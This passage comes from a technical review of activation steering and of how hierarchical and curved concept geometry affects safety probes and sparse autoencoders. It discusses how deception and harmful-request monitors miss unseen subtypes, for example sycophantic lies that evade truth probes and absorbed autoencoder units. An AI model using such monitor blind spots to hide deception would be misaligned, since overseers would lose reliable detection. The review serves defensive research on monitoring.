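The comparison with a flat probe is the most direct test of curvature in these steering studies. The flat probe had the same network, training data and typical edit size as the hyperbolic probe, and predicted entropy at least as well. Across the two benchmarks, the model answered 48 problems correctly only with the hyperbolic probe and 26 only with the flat one. If the two probes were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. But this calculation ignores variation between training runs, and the researchers trained only one probe of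 each kind per benchmark. Another run might produce a better flat probe or a worse hyperbolic one.

The flat probe may have done poorly because it found bad directions, not because it was flat, since another flat method, the fixed vector, did well. The fixed vector is the difference between the average confident and average uncertain hidden states, scaled to the size of HEST's edits. It gained exactly as much as HEST on MATH-500 but did worse on GSM8K. Over both benchmarks, 39 problems were correct only with HEST and 33 only with the fixed vector, a difference that chance could easily produce.

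The researchers also tried four step lengths for HEST and chose the one that did best on the same two benchmarks. Averaged over all four lengths, the gains were 1.10 points on MATH-500 and 0.17 on GSM8K. They tested the flat probe at only one length, chosen to match HEST's edit size. On the two other models, HEST with its chosen length corrected 49 answers and spoiled 40, a difference that is also well within chance. On the harder OlympiadBench, no step length improved the main model's accuracy with the Busemann readout.

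HEST makes real use of hyperbolic space. About 90% of the main model's points lie between 0.39 and 0.82 of the way to the boundary, where a hyperbolic circle is 1.1 to 2.2 times as long as a flat circle of the same radius. In the image-text models that Kim and colleagues audited, the two lengths differed by at most 2.2%.

Even a reliable gain would not be evidence of a hierarchy, because entropy orders states along a single scale and the probe never receives a tree. None of these studies tried a more direct test of hyperbolic concepts, which would be to steer from "owl" to "dog" and check whether the path passes near "animal", as the geodesic does in a hyperbolic embedding of a concept tree.

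### Other explanations for the gains

Much of the harm from ordinary steering in the HEST experiments came from the size of the edits, which were applied at every token. The vector that lowered the MATH-500 score by 4.2 points was about a third as long as the hidden state, while a probe step about a fifth of that vector's size lowered the score by only 0.2 points. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reports that hidden states lie in regions that correct small disturbances. A method that takes these regions into account steered between English and Chinese better than steering at a fixed strength did. Choosing the right strength can improve steering whether or not the path is curved.

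The choice of tokens also mattered. With the same probe and a similar edit size, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.8 points when HEST edited uncertain tokens and fell by 0.4 when it edited the starts of reasoning steps. Accuracy also rose by 1.8 points with the fixed vector once the researchers shrank it and applied it only to uncertain tokens. Each comparison involves only a handful of problems, but together they suggest that the timing and strength of edits matter at least as much as geometry.

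A third possibility is that curved methods help because they preserve the length of the hidden state. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the hidden state turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it by 41%. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated these two effects in seven language models. Concepts depended mainly on angle, but length affected how stable steering was. In the opening example, doubling the length of the straight midpoint would put it exactly on the circle, and this requires knowing only the circle's radius. But for personas, preserving length raised coherence only from 0.58 to 0.60, so it explains little of that method's gain.

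Curved methods also tend to use more information. A spline from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while a straight line uses only the two ends. A fairer baseline would join the same averages with straight segments. On the weekday circle, this path is never more than 0.1 from the curve. The chain of neighbouring personas is a baseline of this kind, and it achieved most of the gain in coherence. In HEST, the two probes use the same network, so extra parameters cannot explain the gap between them. But the fixed vector matched the hyperbolic probe on MATH-500 with far fewer parameters.

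### When straight steering suffices

A straight step is enough when only the end of the path matters. Adding the difference of means moves the average hidden state for one value exactly to the average for another, whatever the shape of the curve between them. A straight step is also enough when the values are close together. On a circle, the midpoint of the straight line falls short of the curve by 3% of the radius for values 30 degrees apart and by 13% for values 60 degrees apart.

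Straight steering is less suitable when the intermediate values matter, such as a mean of 500 between 300 and 700, or when one vector has to work from many starting points. Straight segments between known values may still be enough. A curved path is worth the extra work if it beats those segments when both methods edit the same dimensions and tokens by the same amount.

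## Consequences for safety probes and sparse autoencoders

Developers can train detectors for harmful requests or deceptive answers only on the kinds already collected. If "harmful" is a parent concept with many subtypes, a linear probe trained on one subtype can miss another, even in a flat space. Hierarchy also causes a well-documented fault in sparse autoencoders, where the unit for a broad concept fails to activate on some examples of that concept. Curved concepts cause different problems, which researchers have hardly tested on safety concepts.

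### A probe that has seen one kind of harm

Suppose the hidden states of harmless requests lie around the origin, while the hidden state of each harmful request has a shared component s of length 1 and a component of length 1.5 specific to its subtype, such as weapons or fraud. All these components are perpendicular to one another, as in the flat hierarchies of the output layer.

A weapons request then lies at s + 1.5e₁, where e₁ is a direction of length 1. A difference-of-means probe trained on weapons uses this vector as its weights. Weapons requests score 1² + 1.5² = 3.25, harmless ones score 0, and the threshold halfway between them is 1.63. A fraud request at s + 1.5e₂ shares only s with the probe, so it scores 1 and the probe classifies it as harmless.

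Training on four subtypes together fixes this. Their average contains the whole of s but only a quarter of each subtype's own part, so the trained subtypes score 1 + 1.5²/4 = 1.56 and the threshold falls to 0.78. A fifth, unseen subtype still scores 1, so the probe now catches it. With n subtypes whose own parts have length a, the threshold is (1 + a²/n)/2, and the probe catches an unseen subtype whenever n is greater than a², which here means training on at least three subtypes.

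Real hidden states scatter around their averages, so the next table includes random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Subtypes in training | AUC, seen subtype | AUC, unseen subtype | Unseen subtype caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
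| One | 0.99 | 0.78 | 24% | 4% |
| Four | 0.96 | 0.87 | 64% | 11% |
| Very many | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |

The probe trained on one subtype has an AUC of 0.78 on the unseen one but catches only 24% of it. AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it can be high even when the threshold is badly placed. The drawback of broader training is that the probe gets slightly worse at the subtypes it has seen and flags more harmless requests.

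Better harmless examples can achieve the same thing. If a harmless question about weapons in a museum also contains the weapons part 1.5e₁, subtracting the averages cancels that part. The probe is then s alone, with a threshold of 0.5, and it detects fraud after training only on weapons. This works only if the subtype's own part represents the topic and not the particular kind of harm.

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) assumed that linear probes trained on some combinations of concepts work on all the others, and give the same probabilities whichever combinations they were trained on. They proved that each concept must then add its own vector to the representation, and that the vectors for different concepts must be perpendicular. They found only part of this structure in three families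 of vision models. The theorem covers new combinations of familiar concepts, such as a familiar harm and a familiar topic that were not paired in training, but not a kind of harm that is missing from the training data.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

The most thorough test of transfer is by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. But they almost completely failed (AUC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief. They did no better when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that true statements counted as lies.

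A single probe trained on all the types of deception did well on each, so a general direction exists, although training on one type does not find it. This matches the weapons and fraud example, but the experiment tested the probe on types it was trained on. Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe. They also cite Liu and others, who found that probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. That result is closer to the prediction for an unseen subtype.

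The example also shows why nearly perpendicular probes are weak evidence against a shared concept. The probes for weapons and fraud have a cosine of 1/3.25, or 0.31, although both contain s in full. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) reports cosines below 0.5 between most pairs of truth probes and concludes that there is no universal direction for truth. Probes that share a general direction could produce the same cosines.

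Ying and colleagues proposed a better measure of similarity between two probes w and w′:

wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw · w′ᵀΣw′),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. It gives little weight to directions in which the hidden states barely vary. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe must also be accurate, so the 98% is less surprising than it looks. The gap between the two measures still matters, because it means that ordinary angles between probes are a poor guide to whether they will transfer.

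Probes can fail more badly than in the example, where an unseen subtype always scores above harmless requests on average, so its AUC can't fall below 0.5. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain statements ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10, with an AUC near 0, though the same kind of probe handled negation well in the middle layers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.18 to 0.47 when probes trained on one question set, TruthfulQA, were applied to another, HaluEval. A new linear probe for HaluEval reached 0.99. In these cases the concept is still linear within each dataset, but the dataset-specific parts point in conflicting directions rather than perpendicular ones.

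The topic of a lie seems to matter much less than the kind of lie. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, had a perfect AUC on other subjects, such as science. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probes may have learned the template.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found a similar contrast with 2,000 deception probes in Gemma 2 9B. They had the model repeat the same facts after being told to be honest or dishonest, and trained each probe to distinguish the two cases. The wording of these instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. The table gives the average AUC over ten test sets.

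| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Generic instruction to deceive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each set | 0.797 |

The last row is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each set after seeing the results. The probe that scored best on half of a test set also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choice wasn't only luck. On artificial data with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases. Probes trained directly on the test scenarios reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Linear probes can therefore separate honest from deceptive answers in these scenarios, but it is difficult to find the right direction without training examples from the same scenarios.

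Detecting a concept may also require a different level of the hierarchy than controlling it. When Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along directions specific to one type of truth, the log-odds of correct answers rose by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test questions were all factual, which favours the specific directions. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also describes cases in which success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not coincide.

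After removing the general directions, Ying and colleagues found others that worked for only one type of truth. They also found directions that several types shared, but these groups of types overlapped instead of nesting as they would in a tree. A hierarchy is therefore a useful approximation for truth, but probe designers should not expect a clean taxonomy.

### Harmful requests, refusal and regions

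One study seems to show that subtypes of harm hardly matter. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful request in Llama 3.1 8B, from racial hate to employment scams. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probe vectors. With 55 subtypes, the example above would give 32%. Reaching 95% would require each subtype's own part to be at most 0.23 times as long as the shared part.

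Average accuracy fell from 90% to 65% when the researchers tested the probes on harmful requests and school maths problems from other datasets, even though the part unique to each probe is so short that any of them should transfer easily. The shared direction may therefore represent more than harm. All the harmful training prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, so differences in style could also produce a shared direction. Each probe was also trained on only ten harmful prompts.

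Other evidence also supports a common component. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting the weights behind one type of harmful output also substantially reduced other types. This result concerns how a model writes harmful text, which may differ from how it recognises a harmful request.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used harmless examples with the same alarming words as the harmful ones, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos trained each probe on seven of eight groups of prompts and tested it on the eighth. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than a text-only classifier's, so they detected more than vocabulary. But the groups differ in wording, not in the kind of harm. On prompts from other datasets, the probes flagged 29 to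 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

Tsatsos also applied the probes unchanged to later models trained from the same base models. The direction between safe and unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC never fell by more than 0.015. An auditor may therefore be able to reuse a probe on a model's successors, though the probe may not detect a new kind of harm. But further training can weaken transfer. When Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on sycophantic lies, the AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

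Refusal also seems to need several directions, although earlier work described a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Wollschläger and colleagues argued in 2025 that refusal involves a cone, which consists of all the combinations of a few directions with no negative weights. Steering along any direction in the cone can affect refusal, so a developer who monitors or protects only one may overlook the others. The cone lies in flat space, so linear tools still apply, but they need more than one vector.

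A safety classifier can also combine several linear probes to define a region. In the Safety Polytope method, which Xin Chen, Yarden As and Andreas Krause introduced in 2025, each probe defines one flat boundary. The method classifies a hidden state as safe only if it lies on the safe side of every boundary, so the safe region is a polytope. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), Uehara, Imai and colleagues trained such classifiers for 14 categories of harm. When they passed the hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B through a sparse autoencoder before classifying them, two boundaries worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95 to 99%.

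Uehara and colleagues also tried cone-shaped boundaries. On all categories combined, the cones reached 95.6% accuracy and the polytope 94.0%. They attribute the gap to the cone method scaling all its vectors to the same length, which the polytope method did not do. Nine of the 36 cones opened to 90 degrees, which makes them flat boundaries. The result is therefore only weak evidence that harmful requests need curved boundaries.

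High accuracy on known categories brought little extra protection. In a test of 482 prompts with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the polytope raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. The researchers did not test new kinds of harm. In the example, a polytope with a separate boundary for each of four subtypes would miss the fifth, which scores 1 on every probe, below the threshold of 1.63. Shah and colleagues combined their 55 probes in a similar way, by taking the highest score. A single probe trained on all four subtypes together catches the fifth.

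A region can also contain most examples of a concept without excluding examples of others. Tang and colleagues fitted each concept with a cone of directions and a range of vector lengths. For categories of word meaning in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the regions contained 94% of new examples of their concepts. But in a balanced test set, only 57% of the inputs inside a region belonged to its concept.

### Why the "animal" unit falls silent on dogs

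Each unit in a sparse autoencoder has a dictionary direction of length 1 and an activation that is zero or positive. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, which keeps the number of active units small.

Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and every dog is an animal. The hidden state for a dog is then animal + dog. Two separate units describe it with activations of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single merged unit pointing along (animal + dog)/√2 describes it just as well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training penalises total activation, so it favours the merged unit, and the "animal" unit stops activating on dogs. It still activates on cats and horses, so anyone who looks at the examples that activate it most strongly will conclude that it detects animals.

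Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this fault feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They trained a small autoencoder on four artificial concepts and showed that hierarchy causes the fault. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. But when one concept occurred only together with a broader one, the unit for the broader concept stopped responding whenever the narrower concept was present.

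They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of words as the broad concepts. One unit appeared to detect words that start with S but did not respond to "short". A second unit, specific to "short", responded instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the linear probe for S, about a fifth of the first unit's, but it was about five times as active. The second unit had taken on the information about the first letter, since deleting it no longer had much effect on the model's spelling once the researchers had removed the S direction from it.

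Chanin and colleagues measured the absorption rate as the number of absorbed words divided by the number that a linear probe classified correctly. They counted a word as absorbed only if all the main units for the letter were inactive and one other unit had a clearly dominant effect, so the measure probably underestimates the problem. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, and no autoencoder identified first letters as well as a linear probe.

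The linear probe avoids the problem because it is applied directly to the hidden state. In the example, the probe for "animal" still gives animal · (animal + dog) = 1 for a dog. A safety monitor that relies on one unit for deception could miss a common kind of deception that has its own unit, while a linear probe on the same hidden states might detect it. One safeguard is to sum all the units' contributions along the probe's direction. In the example, the merged unit contributes 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, which recovers the missing "animal" signal.

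A strong sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect, and *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for it. Suppose k subtypes are active at once, and each has its own part of length α in addition to the shared parent. Describing only the parent leaves a squared error of kα² but saves k − 1 units. If each active unit costs λ, this is cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1).

For α = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 with two active subtypes and 0.28 with ten. Above the limit, the autoencoder keeps the broad concept but loses the details, so a monitor might detect harm without identifying its kind.

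### Autoencoders built for hierarchies

Matryoshka autoencoders put units into nested groups. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train each group to reconstruct the hidden state without the units outside it. If the smallest group has a unit for "animal" but none for dogs, the squared error on a dog is 2 when the "animal" unit is inactive and 1 when it is active. Training therefore favors activating the "animal" unit on dogs, and a unit outside the group can supply the dog-specific part.

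*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that this design substantially reduces absorption in Gemma-2-2B compared with other designs, but that some problems remain. For example, two training runs may not find the same broad concepts.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six autoencoder designs on image data. For most designs, they built a hierarchy by linking two units when the broader one was usually active along with the narrower one. The table gives the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

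| Design | Units in the hierarchy | Greatest depth | Units at depth 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (TopK) | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Units trained in separate groups (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchy fixed in advance (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – |

Only the Matryoshka design with nested sparsity, which limits how many units may be active at each level, produced a deep hierarchy. It grouped kinds of birds sensibly but also placed angels under birds. It put swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", presumably because CLIP learns from captions, which use the same word for both. H-SAE has the most units in the table because its hierarchy is built in, but its supposedly narrower units were often no more specific than the broader ones.

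Grandien and colleagues also found a soft form of absorption, in which the broad unit stays active but weakens as the narrow one gets stronger. Matryoshka training reduced the cases where the broad unit didn't activate at all, but did not eliminate this weakening. A monitor with a fixed threshold can miss a concept when the unit responds too weakly, just as it can when the unit doesn't respond. The researchers suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent activations may be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent activations.

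*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) uses matching pursuit to change how the autoencoder chooses its units. The autoencoder selects the unit that best matches the hidden state, subtracts that unit's contribution, and repeats with the remainder. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the unit just chosen, and in practice it was also nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. This suits a hierarchy in which each step down the tree is perpendicular to the parent.

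The selection rule alone does not prevent absorption, however. For a dog, the hidden state's dot product is 1 with the "animal" unit and 1.41 with the merged unit. If the dictionary contains the merged unit, matching pursuit chooses it first, leaving nothing for the "animal" unit to reconstruct. Whether the method helps therefore depends on which units training produces. In the image comparison, matching pursuit left too few pairs of units active together to build any hierarchy on CLIP. Grandien and colleagues obtained a hierarchy by linking units with a different similarity measure, but it had little meaning.

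### Many units for one curve

Sparsity also splits up curved concepts, for a reason unrelated to hierarchy. On a circle of radius 1, such as an idealised circle of weekdays, four units pointing in the positive and negative directions of two axes can describe every point exactly. But describing a point halfway between two neighbouring units requires both, and their activations add up to 1.41. That total falls to 1.08 with eight evenly spaced units and to 1.02 with sixteen. If only one unit may be active, keeping the error below 10% takes 32 units.

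The penalty thus favors covering one circle with many units, each responding to a short arc. Engels and colleagues had to group similar units to find the weekday circle in GPT-2. Someone who examines the units one at a time sees separate concepts and may miss that they form an ordered sequence. If the severity of a threat lay along such a curve, a monitor based on one unit would detect only a narrow range of severity.

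One remedy is to let a single dictionary entry span several dimensions; two would be enough for a circle. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes such a design and tests it for absorption on first letters and families of concepts.

### Changes to the tools and missing tests

Hierarchy and curvature call for different changes.

| Tool | Change for a hierarchy | Change for a curved concept |
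|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Train on several subtypes, with harmless examples on the same topics | Read several coordinates instead of one |
| Steering vector | Choose between the general direction and a specific one | Pass through known intermediate values when they matter |
| Sparse autoencoder | Use nested groups and check broad units against a linear probe | Group units that cover the same curve, or use entries with several dimensions |

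The changes for hierarchy have more evidence, and developers can make most of them with existing linear methods. Testing should also change. A developer can leave one whole subtype out of both training and threshold setting, then report the share of its examples that the probe catches. An AUC on familiar subtypes cannot replace this figure. If separate domains use separate subspaces, as Sakata and colleagues found for taxonomies, the test should leave out whole domains too.

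The absorption studies used first letters, families of concepts and images, and did not measure how often a unit for deception or harm fails to activate when it should. The remedies for absorption have not been tested on a working safety monitor either. Researchers have tried steering along curves to change behaviours such as power-seeking, but their experiments did not isolate the effect of curvature.

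The closest safety experiment on hyperbolic geometry is the unpublished HPS project on harmful requests, which had mixed results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes for deception, which can show whether nonlinearity helps but doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. A direct test would compare a linear probe, a nonlinear Euclidean probe and a hyperbolic probe on a kind of deception left out of their training, with all three set to flag the same share of honest answers.
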